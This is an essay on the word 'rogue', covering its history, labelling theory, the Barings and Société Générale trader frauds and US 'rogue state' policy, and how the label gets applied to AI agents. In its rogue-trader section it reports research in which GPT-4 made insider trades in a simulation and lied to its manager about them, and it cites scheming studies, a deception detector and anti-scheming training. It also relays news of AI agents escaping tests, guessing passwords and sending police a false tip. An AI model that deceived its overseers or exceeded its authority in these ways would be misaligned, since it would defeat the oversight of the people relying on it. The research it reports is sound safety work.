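# What the word "rogue" brings to AI from rogue traders, rogue states and rogue programs

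## The word "rogue" and how a label carries assumptions

"Rogue" describes a person, animal or thing that is no longer controlled by whoever ought to control it. English speakers applied the word to vagrants in the sixteenth century, to elephants in the nineteenth, and more recently to bank traders, governments and computer programs. In 2026 the press began using it for artificial intelligence, particularly AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal.

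*Legal Liability for the AI Geniuses?* (2026), a round-up of AI news in Science and Culture Today, includes an item under the headline "Rogue AI agents are hitting U.S. banks now". The item relies on a single sentence from Axios. On 22 October, Axios reported that large American banks were detecting "unauthorized third-party AI agents operating inside customer accounts", and that some of these agents appeared to be trying to do things their users had not asked for.

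Those are two different problems. Suppose a customer gives an agent her password and tells it to move her savings to an account that pays more interest, and it does. The agent did as she asked, but the bank considers it unauthorised because it never agreed to let software log in under her name. Suppose instead that the agent closes an account she wanted to keep. Now she is the one with a complaint, possibly against the company that built the agent. "Third-party" could also cover an agent that a thief sends into other people's accounts. The headline fits all these cases, so someone who reads only the headline cannot tell whether somebody should block a login, repair a product or call the police.

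### From vagrant to spaceship computer

Nobody has settled where the word "rogue" comes from. Michael Quinion, in *Rogue* (2000), derives it from *roger*, a slang term for a beggar who posed as a poor scholar, and traces *roger* to the Latin *rogare*, to ask. The etymologist Anatoly Liberman, in *Old Slang* (2010), rejects the Latin origin. He guesses instead that the word comes from a French name for the devil, but admits that no text records that name. French also has an adjective *rogue*, meaning haughty, and Breton has *rog*, but Quinion thinks the Breton word is at most related to the English one. The word's date is also uncertain. Liberman puts its first appearance in a text in 1561, while Merriam-Webster's entry for *rogue* dates the noun to the fifteenth century.

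The early meaning of "rogue" is much better established than its origin. In cant, the private slang of thieves and beggars, a rogue ranked fourth in a supposed hierarchy of villains. Green's Dictionary of Slang's *rogue* quotes an early description of him as "neither so stoute or hardy as the upright man", who ranked above him. The Parliament of England then gave the word a legal definition in *Anno. xiiij. Reginae Elizabethe*, the statutes of 1572, after complaining of murders and thefts by rogues and vagabonds. The definition covered able-bodied people "having not land or master" who could not explain how they got a living, palm-readers, labourers who refused the official wage, and tinkers who wandered without a licence from two justices of the peace. It also covered anyone who went about as a proctor, or somebody else's representative, "without sufficient authority".

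A convicted rogue was to be whipped and burned through the gristle of the right ear with a hot iron, unless "some honest person" took him into service for a year. If he left early, he received the original punishment. The law therefore treated having no master as an offence for the able-bodied poor. *Vagrancy in Early Modern England*, an encyclopedia article from LEMDO, attributes this to a fear of "masterless men", who had no tie to the ruling classes and so had less supervision and less support than other people.

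By Shakespeare's day, Quinion writes, "rogue" had widened to mean any dishonest person, and people already used it playfully of a scamp. The elephant sense appeared only in the nineteenth century, so the word cannot have begun as Sinhalese for an elephant expelled from its herd, a claim one of Quinion's readers had seen on the internet. More probably, English speakers applied their existing word to elephants, perhaps under the influence of the Sinhalese *hora*, thief. James Emerson Tennent, in *Natural History of Ceylon* (1861), equates "Rogues" with *hora allia*, outcasts from the herd. He complains that sportsmen who had met only an enraged animal described elephants in general as "savage, wary, and revengeful", when the description suited the few outcasts at best. Tennent also describes a captive rogue whom the other elephants allowed to stand near them but would not admit to their circle.

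Charles Darwin reports in the *Origin of Species*, at Darwin Online, that seed-raisers with an established variety pull up the "rogues", the plants that "deviate from the proper standard", rather than picking out the best ones. In this gardening sense, the word means that a plant fails to meet the seed seller's standard, and doesn't imply disobedience.

The phrase "go rogue" is younger still. The earliest examples that Ammon Shea could find, in *We're Going Rogue*, date from 1924, 1928 and 1931, and all three concern elephants. The phrase was already used both for incurable bad character and for behavior that pain might explain. A circus man said in 1928 that an elephant that goes rogue "never reforms", while a Dallas newspaper in 1931 suspected that the cause was a tusk growing into the animal's cheek.

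In October 2008, a Republican insider complained that the vice-presidential candidate Sarah Palin had begun to "go rogue". Fiction writers were already applying the phrase to machines. For Language Log's *Going rogue*, the linguist Mark Liberman checked the first fifty results in Google Books. More than half concerned robots, spaceship computers and other intelligent machines, or fantasy creatures such as vampires and elves. Spies pursuing a private agenda without their handlers' approval were a close second.

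### What a label can carry

Mark Liberman notes in his post that "go" with an adjective like "rogue" marks a change of state, often for the worse, as in go bad, go crazy or go bankrupt. Writing that an AI agent "went rogue" therefore implies that it used to behave, which may be false. Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* (2026) has "rogue AI" in its headline, but it explains that safety limits were missing or incomplete and the agent took the shortest route to the goal its makers had given it. On that account, the agent hadn't changed, and it would have done the same thing on any earlier day with the same goal and the same missing limits.

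An assumption travels easily in this form because nobody has to assert it. A full statement invites the question of how the speaker knows; an adjective beside a noun supplies the same content while the listener attends to the rest of the sentence. In October 2018, after the disappearance of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, President Trump suggested that "rogue killers" might be responsible, a phrase that Merriam-Webster (2018) took up as an example of current usage. Put as a claim, the suggestion would be that no one in the Saudi government ordered the killing, and reporters would ask for the evidence. The adjective conveys much of that without the claim. (Whether a choice of words actually shifts people's judgement is a further matter, on which psychologists have run experiments with metaphors.)

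Critics of the 2026 headlines object to different assumptions. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism, meaning that it describes software as if it were a person. Eoin Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, is more concerned with blame. He argues that the label "only lets companies like OpenAI off the hook". He adds that when OpenAI's agents got into American and Australian government databases, they did something the company had not predicted but apparently had not forbidden. His evidence is the wording of a tweet by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, which is weak support for a claim about the agents' restrictions. If he is right, the agents broke none of OpenAI's rules, though they may have broken the database owners' rules. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, the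 security technologist Bruce Schneier takes the same view of blame and compares the agents to a dog. When a dog bites someone, he argues, the owner is responsible and cannot use the excuse that the dog went rogue.

This dispute predates computers. In the preamble to a 1662 poor-relief statute, reproduced by British History Online, Parliament conceded that defects in the law were driving many people to "turn incorrigible Rogues".

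### Becker's account of labels

In *Outsiders* (1963), the sociologist Howard Becker made the general argument that deviant behaviour is behaviour that people label as deviant. Groups make rules, apply them to particular people, and mark those people as outsiders, so "deviance is not a quality of the act the person commits". Earlier researchers had mostly asked why deviants do what they do. Becker's book drew on his observations of jazz musicians and became one of the founding books of what the University of Chicago Magazine's *Who's the deviant here?* calls "labeling theory".

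His strongest example comes from the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski's work in the Trobriand Islands. A youth had an affair with his cousin, which broke the rule against relations within the clan. People knew and disapproved but did nothing. The youth's conduct did not change, but he killed himself after the girl's former lover accused him in public.

Elizabethan players fit this account almost perfectly. *An Acte for punishment of Rogues Vagabonds, and sturdie Beggers* (Parliament of England, 1597–98) "deemed" wandering actors rogues unless a baron or greater lord had authorised them under his hand and seal. Two companies could perform the same play in the same inn yard, and the law would count only the unauthorised one as rogues.

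Becker warns researchers not to expect a single cause behind everyone who shares a label. Some of those people never broke a rule, and many who did break one escaped notice, so the labelled group may have nothing else in common. The warning also applies to lists of AI incidents. Nigerian Tribune's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* puts under one heading some Claude models (made by Anthropic) that reached the internet through a misconfigured test, a Gemini model (made by Google) that guessed passwords, and an Anthropic model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The article names several causes, including excessive permissions and reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route the designers did not want. The cause of each incident has to be worked out from the facts of that incident.

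One objection to Becker is that some acts do harm whatever anybody calls them. A murder victim is still dead, and a company whose servers an AI agent has broken into must still clean up the damage. Becker partly concedes this when he writes that whether an act is deviant depends "in part on the nature of the act" and in part on how others respond. But by the nature of the act he means whether it violates some rule, and an act can do harm where no rule exists, so the objection seems right to that extent. We can still draw a more modest lesson from Becker, that finding out what happened and who was hurt is a separate job from finding out who applied the label and why. Becker himself suggests using "rule-breaking behavior" for the act and "deviant" for the person whom others have labelled.

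### Five questions

When people call something rogue, they usually have a familiar kind of case in mind, and they assume answers from it to questions that nobody has asked aloud. Five of these questions matter most, and we can call a set of default answers to them a *picture*. An ordinary example is a sales representative who has a company card with a limit of £500 a trip and spends £900 on dinner for a client.

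| Question | The employee who overspends |
|---|---|
| Whose rule was broken? | The employer's, in its expenses policy |
| Was the offender inside or outside the body that made the rule? | Inside: the employer hired her and gave her the card |
| Whose purpose did the act serve? | Partly the firm's, if she was trying to win a contract; partly her own, if she enjoyed the dinner |
| Who applied the label, and when? | The finance department, at the end of the month, and perhaps only because the client signed nothing |
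| What remedy follows? | She repays the excess or takes a warning, and the firm lowers the limit or checks large payments sooner |

If a thief steals the card and spends the same £900, the statement shows the same sum, but the offender is an outsider acting entirely for his own purposes, and the firm will cancel the card and go to the police. If a software fault makes the restaurant's payment terminal charge a £450 dinner twice, no one intended the second payment, and warning the employee would be absurd. A manager who hears only that spending on the card "went rogue" is likely to assume the other details match whichever case she met last.

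The fourth question is easy to overlook. If the client had signed, the finance department might have paid the £900 without comment, even though the employee would have broken the same rule by the same amount.

### Agents and other terms

The sales representative is an *agent* in the legal sense, someone who acts on behalf of another person or firm, called the *principal*. The power the principal gives the agent, with its limits, is *delegated authority*; here it is the card and the £500. The false proctors in the statute of 1572 claimed to be agents but had no such authority.

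An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The term describes what the software does, not who authorised it or who must pay for damage. Unlike an employee, a program cannot owe an employer a duty or repay £400, so responsibility has to fall on some person or firm. The Nigerian Tribune lists four candidates: the developer of the model, the provider of the infrastructure, the business that deploys the agent and the person who uses it. In the bank example, there may be two different permissions to look for, one from the customer and one from the bank.

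*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI system can or will do, which testers usually intend to isolate from real systems. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* defines a loss-of-control incident as one in which an AI system acts outside its intended rules, goals or oversight, so that its operators have trouble stopping, steering or reversing it. Researchers and security bodies have also defined "rogue" AI, but their definitions do not all match.

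A plainer term for the act itself is *unsanctioned action*, meaning one that the people running an AI agent had not authorised, whatever its cause. The cause may be misalignment, a badly configured evaluation or an instruction that somebody forgot to write.

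## Rogue traders: Barings in 1995 and Société Générale in 2008

*Accounting for Greed* (Krawiec, 2000) defines a rogue trader as a market professional who buys or sells securities, commodities or derivatives without authority, often with the firm's own money. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share index.) The two best-known cases are Nick Leeson, whose losses destroyed the London merchant bank Barings in February 1995, and Jérôme Kerviel, who cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in January 2008. Managers at both banks thought the men's work carried almost no risk.

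### What Leeson was allowed to trade

Leeson moved to Singapore in 1992 and became general manager and head trader of a small subsidiary, Barings Futures Singapore. He dealt mostly in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Many of these contracts were tied to the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese share prices. Nikkei futures traded in both Singapore and Osaka, sometimes at slightly different prices.

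Besides carrying out clients' orders, Leeson was allowed to trade only to profit from the price difference between two Nikkei contracts, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Barings called this "switching". He would buy the cheaper contract and sell the more expensive one at the same time, then reverse both trades once the prices had come together. If the Nikkei fell in the meantime, he would lose on the contract he had bought and gain about as much on the one he had sold.

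Leeson instead held positions with no offsetting trades, which made them bets on the direction of the market. He also sold options, which his mandate never allowed. The buyer of an option pays a fee for the right to trade later at a fixed price. The seller keeps the fee if the market stays calm, but can owe a very large sum if it doesn't. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that quotes at length from the official British inquiry, dates the start of his unauthorised trading almost to his first days on the exchange.

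### Account 88888

In July 1992 Leeson opened an account numbered 88888. Its stated purpose, according to the National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings*, was to record mistakes by inexperienced staff. He had a systems consultant remove the account from the daily reports to London, and he used it to store his losing trades.

He also used it to fake profits. On the exchange floor he traded between account 88888 and a legitimate switching account, which the exchange permitted at the market price. Afterwards he told the settlements staff to change the price in the firm's books. On 20 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 6,984 contracts from the switching account at 18,950 each. In the books, the average price was 19,019. Each point was worth ¥500 a contract, so the 69-point difference gave the switching account a false profit of about ¥240 million and added the same amount to the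 losses in account 88888.

The account also had to look empty whenever somebody drew up a balance sheet. From early 1993, in most months, Leeson had his staff enter a false sum at the month's end to cancel the balance, then reverse the entry the next day. This detail comes from Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a barristers' summary of a later High Court judgment. The inquiry's figures, which *Not Just One Man* reproduces, compare what Leeson's managers saw with what had happened:

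| Period | Result that Leeson reported | Actual result | Total hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8m profit | £21m loss | £23m |
| 1994 | £28.5m profit | £185m loss | £208m |
| 1995, up to the collapse | £18.6m profit | £619m loss | £827m |

Barings might have survived the losses to the end of 1994, since its recorded capital was around £350 million. But Leeson had sold options that would make money only if the Nikkei stayed around 19,000 to 20,000, and the index fell sharply after an earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January 1995. Leeson bought more and more futures, which would make money if the index recovered, and by 22 February he held more than 60,000 contracts. About a quarter of the eventual loss came on a single day. Administrators took over the bank on 26 February, and the cost of closing his positions brought the total loss to £927 million.

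### What his superiors could have seen

In August 1994 Barings' internal auditors reported on the Singapore office, where Leeson ran both trading and the back office, the department that records and settles trades. They called this "an excessive concentration of powers" and wanted him to give up four duties, including signing cheques and supervising the back-office team. A senior manager in Singapore promised that Leeson would do so at once, but Leeson kept all four.

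The judge in the 2003 case found that this double role was common at small Singapore brokers, and that it had added only slightly to the risk in 1992 and 1993, although people who retell the story usually treat it as the fatal mistake.

Barings had less excuse for missing the warning signs in the money it sent to Leeson. Its offices in London and Tokyo sent Singapore US$835 million in the first two months of 1995. Many of Leeson's requests split the sum exactly in half between clients' trades and the bank's own, which real trading would hardly ever produce. The group treasurer noticed this but "put it down to poor book-keeping". The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, told the House of Commons that Barings believed it was lending clients more than £300 million, against collateral of only about £31 million, and did not ask why (Hansard 1995). He added that nobody at Barings had accepted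 responsibility for Leeson's activities for the whole of 1994.

Account 88888 still appeared in the margin file that went to London, which listed the deposits that an exchange demands against possible losses. On 11 January 1995 the Singapore exchange wrote to Barings about a shortfall of some US$116 million in the account, which its own system listed as belonging to a client. The manager who received the letter let Leeson draft the reply. On 27 January the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, also asked about Barings' positions. Managers in London were not alarmed, because they thought that every position had an opposite one to cancel it.

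Singapore's own inspectors blamed "institutional incompetence", as the South China Morning Post's *Barings management blamed for collapse* reported.

### Kerviel's invented trades

Kerviel worked in Paris on Société Générale's Delta One desk. He traded turbo warrants, a kind of option sold to investors, and, much like Leeson, was meant to profit from small price differences between matched positions. Prosecutors accused him of exceeding the €125 million limit authorised for the whole desk, according to the 2014 ruling of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal and civil cases. By January 2008 Kerviel alone held about €50 billion of futures on European share indices.

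Leeson had put real trades in an account that London didn't look at. Kerviel left his real trades in the books and entered fake ones opposite them, so that his overall position looked small. A fake trade can be discovered when someone asks the other party to confirm it or to pay. International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth* reports that Kerviel's fake trades included deals with a deferred start date, which delayed such requests, and deals with another part of Société Générale. When colleagues asked questions, he could show them documents. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008) lists seven occasions on which he used forged emails.

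Although the affair ended in a very large loss, Kerviel was hiding gains for much of the period. By the end of 2007 he was about €1.4 billion ahead, far more than he could have earned within his limits, and he reported only a small part of it because the full figure would have revealed the size of his bets.

In November 2007 Eurex, a derivatives exchange based in Germany, wrote to Société Générale twice with questions about Kerviel's trading. Eurex saw only his real purchases, not the invented trades that appeared to offset them. The bank's compliance staff put the questions to Kerviel and based their answers on his explanations. Barings had also relied on Leeson to answer an exchange's query about his positions.

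The bank's inspectors concluded that control staff had generally followed their procedures but did not detect the fraud before 18 January 2008. In the French text of the findings, Société Générale adds that staff did not systematically go beyond the checks the procedures required. PricewaterhouseCoopers, in a review published at the same time, found a "mismatch" between control resources and the amount of trading, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*. The Mail & Guardian's *SocGen rogue trader may have had accomplice* (2008) reported that the inspectors also suspected a trading assistant of entering almost 15% of the fictitious trades, though they had not been able to question him.

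Over three days from 21 January, the bank sold Kerviel's positions into a falling market. It put the net loss at €4.9 billion. Kerviel admitted the fictitious trades but insisted that his superiors had known about his excesses, which they denied to investigators, according to the French news site Mediapart.

### Who paid for Société Générale's loss

French courts convicted Kerviel of forgery, breach of trust and computer offences. They sentenced him to five years in prison and at first ordered him to repay the entire €4.9 billion. In 2014 the Cour de cassation upheld the conviction but threw out the damages. The Paris appeal court had found that the bank's own faults helped the fraud to grow, but had ignored those faults when it calculated the damages (Le Club des juristes, 2016). The high court departed from its traditional case law by letting a victim's fault reduce the award (Les Petites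 Affiches, 2016).

On 23 September 2016 the appeal court in Versailles held that Kerviel was "partially responsible" and cut what he owed to €1 million, about one five-thousandth of the loss. The judges reasoned that, however cunning he had been, the loss could not have happened without the bank's "woefully inadequate" checks, as Business Recorder's *French 'rogue trader' Kerviel must pay 1.0 million euros to bank* (2016) translates the phrase.

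Société Générale (2016) nevertheless said it was satisfied, because the court had recognised that Kerviel was liable. How the judges divided the blame mattered for the bank's taxes as well as for the €1 million. The bank had received a €2.2 billion tax break because of the loss, and the journalist Martine Orange wrote in *SocGen faces 2.2 bln tax break refund over its responsibility* that the ruling exposed it to a demand for repayment.

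Kerviel also contested his dismissal, arguing that an employer who provokes or permits an employee's fault can't sack him for grave misconduct. The Paris appeal court rejected this argument, holding that serious gaps in the bank's controls had made the fraud possible but did not make his faults any less grave. The Cour de cassation (2021) quotes that reasoning in its ruling on his further appeal. The bank's failings therefore eliminated nearly all of the damages he owed, but they did not shorten his sentence or, in the appeal court's view, make his sacking unfair.

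### Why a firm might put up with it

Krawiec distinguishes between rogue traders who exceed a *risk limit*, which caps how much a trader may stake, and those who hide their losses to get past a *loss limit*, which caps how much a trader may lose before the firm steps in. Leeson did both. Toshihide Iguchi, at the New York branch of Japan's Daiwa Bank, kept to low-risk trades in American government bonds, but in 1983 he lost $50,000 and did not report it. By 1995 he had made some thirty thousand unauthorised trades trying to win the money back, and had lost $1.1 billion.

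Her main argument is that firms tolerate some rogue trading because it pays. When a trader breaks a risk limit and makes a profit, the shareholders and everyone above him make money too. His own bonus is typically 10% to 12% of his net profits, while the firm bears his losses and he risks at most his job. If he does well for long enough, his managers watch him less closely, and he can take even larger risks. Howard Rubin lost $377 million at Merrill Lynch and was suspended from the industry for nine months, and then Bear Stearns, another large firm, hired him.

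A bank could check every trade and change the way it pays its staff, but Krawiec thinks it would lose a lot by doing so. When Salomon Brothers began paying many employees partly in shares they could not sell for five years, 20 of its 200 managing directors left, and the firm abandoned the plan.

This reasoning applies better to risk limits than to loss limits, because a manager has no obvious gain from a loss that an employee is hiding from him. To explain hidden losses, Krawiec turns to psychology. In experiments, people who had chosen to fund a failing division or hire a disappointing employee kept supporting that choice longer than people who had inherited it. The managers who had promoted Leeson and praised his profits had a similar reason to keep believing in him.

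Krawiec calls her ideas preliminary and admits that most of the evidence is anecdotal, because a rogue trader who keeps winning is never discovered. Barings supports only part of her theory. Its managers had good reason not to ask awkward questions, because the draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million after the bank had set aside the same amount for bonuses. But managers can choose to tolerate only what they know about, and London appears to have believed that Leeson's positions were safe. Just before the collapse, it had advanced Singapore twice the group's capital. Managers who knew that the money was going into one enormous bet on the Nikkei would have been risking their own jobs, so negligence seems a better explanation than deliberate tolerance.

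### When a star becomes a rogue

Leeson lost US$296 million in 1994, and at the end of that year his bosses proposed a bonus of US$720,000 for him. Two months later he was known around the world as a rogue trader. *Financial Edgework and the Persistence of Rogue Traders* (Mark Wexler, 2010) and *Rogue Logics* (Christopher Land, Scott Loren and Jörg Metelmann, 2014) both argue that a trader who takes forbidden risks is a "star" while he wins and becomes a "rogue" only once he loses. *Rogue Logics* also draws on the philosopher Jacques Derrida's writing about rogue states.

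This is what we would expect from Howard Becker's account of labels, and Krawiec gives some supporting evidence. After a scandal over false bids at Salomon Brothers in 1991, the chairman of the American securities regulator said that investigators had found false statements and phantom records at "virtually 100 percent" of the firms trading government bonds. Very few of the people responsible became known as rogues.

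The claim is convincing about when people start calling a trader rogue, but much less so if it means that nothing was wrong until the money had gone. Leeson was having false entries made in 1993, when the bank was thriving and could have absorbed his losses. Kerviel is an even clearer case, because he was falsifying his records while he was well ahead. If he had closed his positions at the end of 2007 and secured the €1.4 billion gain for the bank, he would still have forged the emails and misled his managers about the risk they were running.

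The claim has more force where there is no concealment. Suppose a desk manager sees that a trader is over his limit, says nothing and accepts the profit. The written limit still exists, but everyone on the desk has learned to ignore it, and a manager who calls the trader a rogue after a losing week is changing the rule retroactively. Kerviel said his own case was like this. The forged emails are evidence against his account, but they are not conclusive, since a trader might deceive the control department with his desk manager's knowledge.

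### Whose trades were they?

Leeson had no permission to sell options, yet Barings owed money on the options he sold. Lawyers explain such results by distinguishing two kinds of authority. *Actual authority* is the authority the principal has given the agent, either in words or by putting him in a job that plainly includes it. *Apparent authority* is the authority an outsider can reasonably believe the agent has, because of how the principal has presented him. If the outsider relies on that appearance, the principal must keep to the deal, even if he had privately forbidden it.

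The restaurant in the expenses example can therefore keep its £900. It saw a representative with a valid company card and could not have known about the £500 limit. Barings had likewise put Leeson in charge of a firm that traded on the Singapore exchange, and the traders who dealt with him could not see his instructions from London.

Employers can be liable for the harm their employees do as well as for the deals they make. Under the rule of *vicarious liability*, an employer answers for wrongs committed in the course of the job, and having forbidden the act is not in itself a sufficient defence. In *Rose v Plenty* (1975), a milkman had let children help on his round, against his employer's orders, and one of them was hurt. The English Court of Appeal held the employer liable because the milkman had still been doing the work he was hired for. An employer will usually escape liability if the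 employee leaves his work altogether for some business of his own.

The judge in the 2003 Barings case applied this rule to Leeson's lies. The Singapore subsidiary was suing its auditors, Deloitte & Touche, for failing to catch him, and the auditors replied that Leeson, as the subsidiary's general manager, had deceived them. The judge agreed that the company was vicariously liable for the deception. He still found the auditors negligent on some points, since it was their job to detect such lies, but he counted Leeson's fault as the company's own. He reduced the company's damages by 50% to 80%, depending on the period, because of that fault and the company's failures of supervision.

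A bank may well win at an employment tribunal by arguing that its trader acted without authority, but the same argument will do little to excuse the bank from paying what it owes an exchange on the trades.

### The answers behind "rogue trader"

People who call someone a rogue trader have a fairly definite story in mind, which we can call the *trader picture*: an insider exceeds the authority his institution gave him, often while pursuing what it rewards. He breaks his employer's rules and may also break the criminal law. The institution hired and promoted him, so it could have watched him, and could have stopped him by taking away his access.

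The official inquiry into Barings could not establish Leeson's motives, because he declined to cooperate and it could not get all the documents it wanted from Singapore. Kerviel asked for a bonus of €600,000 for 2007 and received half that, a tiny fraction of the profit he had made for the bank and had to conceal. Both men wanted to look successful, which meant making a profit for the firm. A trader who exceeds his limits in this way differs from one who steals from his employer, because the employer would have welcomed the result if the bets had succeeded.

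The employer usually applies the label after a loss has come to light, and has an interest in a word that blames one person. The remedies are to dismiss and prosecute the trader and to tighten the firm's controls. Before 2014, French case law would also have made the trader liable for the whole loss, but the Versailles ruling left almost all of it with the bank.

### A language model in the trader's job

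In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation in London, gave a language model a trader's job in a text-only simulation. They told GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, that it was managing a fictional firm's investments, and let it read messages and place trades. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* describes the experiment.

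The researchers first put the model under pressure. Its manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed a better quarter, and the model searched for promising trades but found none. A colleague then passed on a tip about a merger that had not been announced. It was clear from the messages that management did not approve of insider trading (trading on information that the public doesn't have). The model could buy the shares or not. Afterwards it had to report to its manager, who asked directly whether it had known about the merger beforehand.

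GPT-4 made the trade in about three-quarters of the runs. In about nine out of ten of those, it concealed the real reason in its report, typically by attributing the trade to market analysis, and it usually repeated the denial when asked directly. It made the trade less often when the researchers removed sources of pressure.

The model behaved much like a rogue trader, down to the false report to a superior, and nobody had told it to lie. Unlike Leeson, it had permission to buy the shares but broke a rule about what information it could use. It also had no bonus or reputation at stake, so a bank's usual explanation for a rogue trader doesn't apply. The researchers had adjusted a single scenario until it produced the behaviour. Their percentages show that a model could act this way under those conditions, but not how often it would do so at a real firm. The result was also an early one, from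 a model that newer ones have long since overtaken.

Alexander Meinke and colleagues, also at Apollo, later reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) that models from several companies deceived their overseers in some tests that used other scenarios. After OpenAI's o1 had deceived its overseers, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions. For *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a simple detector on a model's internal activity and tested it on the insider-trading scenario, among others. It caught 95% to 99% of the model's deceptive answers when set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, but the researchers did not consider it reliable enough to serve as a defence.

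Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo and OpenAI tried to train the behaviour away (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). After the training, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, at a rate of 0.4% across a range of tests, down from 13%. The trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and they found that this awareness accounted for some of the improvement.

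## Rogue states: the American list from 1985 to 2002

When American officials spoke of "rogue states" in the 1990s, they usually meant Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Cuba, though the list varied with the speaker. Unlike a rogue trader, whose bank hired him and can sack him, these governments had no employer. The label has no formal standing in international law, as Litwak (2008) notes. Robert Litwak served on President Clinton's National Security Council staff and later wrote a book criticising the policy.

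### From "outlaw" to "rogue"

In the 1970s American officials used words such as "pariah", "outlaw" and "rogue" mostly for governments that brutalised their own people, with little regard to whether those governments threatened anyone abroad. *Rebels without a conscience* (Homolar, 2011) gives Pol Pot's Cambodia and Idi Amin's Uganda as examples.

President Reagan used a different test, which was whether a state sponsored terrorism against the United States and its allies. In his *Remarks at the Annual Convention of the American Bar Association* (8 July 1985), he accused Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba and Nicaragua of this and called them "outlaw states". He cited CIA evidence of Iranian involvement in 57 attacks in 1983 alone. He called the attacks acts of war, which under international law would give the United States a right to defend itself.

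Reagan's list differed from the State Department's list of terrorist sponsors. The Spectator's *Hollywood Style* (1985), an editorial broadly in favour of acting against such states, complained that Nicaragua and North Korea were on Reagan's list but not the department's, while Syria was on the department's but not Reagan's. Reagan also left out Iraq, which the United States was then supporting in its war against Iran.

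Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, set out a fuller theory in *Confronting Backlash States* (1994). He argued that the United States must contain and eventually transform the regimes in Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya. According to the summary in American Foreign Relations' *Post–cold War Policy*, he thought that they behaved aggressively, were forming closer ties with one another, and had rulers who suppressed human rights and promoted radical ideologies. He also accused them of a "chronic inability to engage constructively with the outside world", and of a siege mentality that led them to seek nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

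"Rogue" soon replaced Lake's "backlash". Saunders, in *Setting Boundaries*, counted the phrase "rogue state" in the Congressional Record and found one use in 1987 and 77 in 1999. Madeleine Albright, Clinton's second secretary of state, sorted the world's countries into advanced industrial states, emerging democracies, failed states and rogues. She once described rogues as existing "with the sole purpose of destroying the system". Steven Mufson recalled the remark in *U.S. Drops Term 'Rogue State'* (2000), when she gave up the term.

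Secretary of State Madeleine Albright dropped the term "rogue states" in a radio interview on 19 June 2000, saying that the countries would now be "states of concern". Reporters spent much of that day's State Department briefing trying to find out what had changed. The spokesman, Richard Boucher, explained that Iran had become more democratic and that other countries had dealt with some American complaints, so one description no longer fitted them all. But he agreed that the new term covered the same countries as the old one, and he would not list them. Asked whether dropping "rogue" weakened the case for a missile defence system, he answered "absolutely not" (U.S. Department of State, *Daily Press Briefing*, 2000). O'Sullivan (2000) observed in *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric* that the administration had changed its words without working out a new strategy.

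George W. Bush's administration brought back the word "rogue" within months of taking office. In the chapter *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends* of its National Security Strategy of September 2002, it said rogue states shared five attributes, which the table shortens.

| Year | Who used which term | Test for the label | Countries named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Reagan: "outlaw states" | Sponsoring terrorism against the United States and its allies | Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Nicaragua |
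| 1994 | Lake: "backlash states" | Aggression, repression, radical ideology, isolation, pursuit of weapons of mass destruction | Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq, Libya |
| 2000 | State Department: "states of concern" | No general test; officials would judge each country separately | The same as before, but the spokesman would not list them |
| 2002 | White House: "rogue states" | Brutality at home, contempt for international law, pursuit of weapons of mass destruction, sponsoring terrorism, hatred of the United States and of "basic human values" | Iraq and North Korea, as examples |

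Hatred of the United States is an odd item in a list of offences because no treaty requires a government to like the country. Sponsoring a bombing, by contrast, breaks a rule that most governments accept.

### Why Cuba and not Syria?

Cuba repressed its people and denounced the United States, but by the 1990s it met few of the other tests. Litwak argued that it was neither developing weapons of mass destruction nor supporting terrorism, while Syria and Pakistan, which were usually left off the list, both had links to terrorism. In the Wilson Center's *"Rogue States" Approach Is Counterproductive, Claims Author of New Book*, he attributed this to the political influence of anti-Castro Cuban-Americans and Washington's need for help from Syria and Pakistan. Syria mattered to the Arab–Israeli peace talks, and Pakistan had been a partner since the Cold War.

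Hoyt (2000), in *"Rogue States" and International Relations Theory*, suggests why a fairly small group of voters could have so much effect. When a foreign country poses a serious danger, the whole public takes an interest and the government has to listen to everyone. Few people care about a country that poses little danger, so those who do care meet hardly any opposition. They can keep sanctions in place but can't persuade the government to go to war.

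This explains why American policy stayed so hostile after Cuba lost its Soviet protector, but not where the hostility came from. Hoyt himself dates Cuba's treatment as a rogue to the early 1960s, when Cuba was a Soviet ally and, in 1962, a base for Soviet missiles.

Sources disagree on whether Syria was on the list. Mail & Guardian's *USA Drops "Rogue State" Classification* (2000) includes it among seven rogue states, with Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Cuba. The same seven countries then made up the State Department's official list of terrorist sponsors. Probably some writers treated the two lists as the same, while officials who chose their own examples tended to leave Syria out. A 2002 news item from U.S. Northern Command on Bush's strategy named Syria as a rogue state and didn't mention Cuba.

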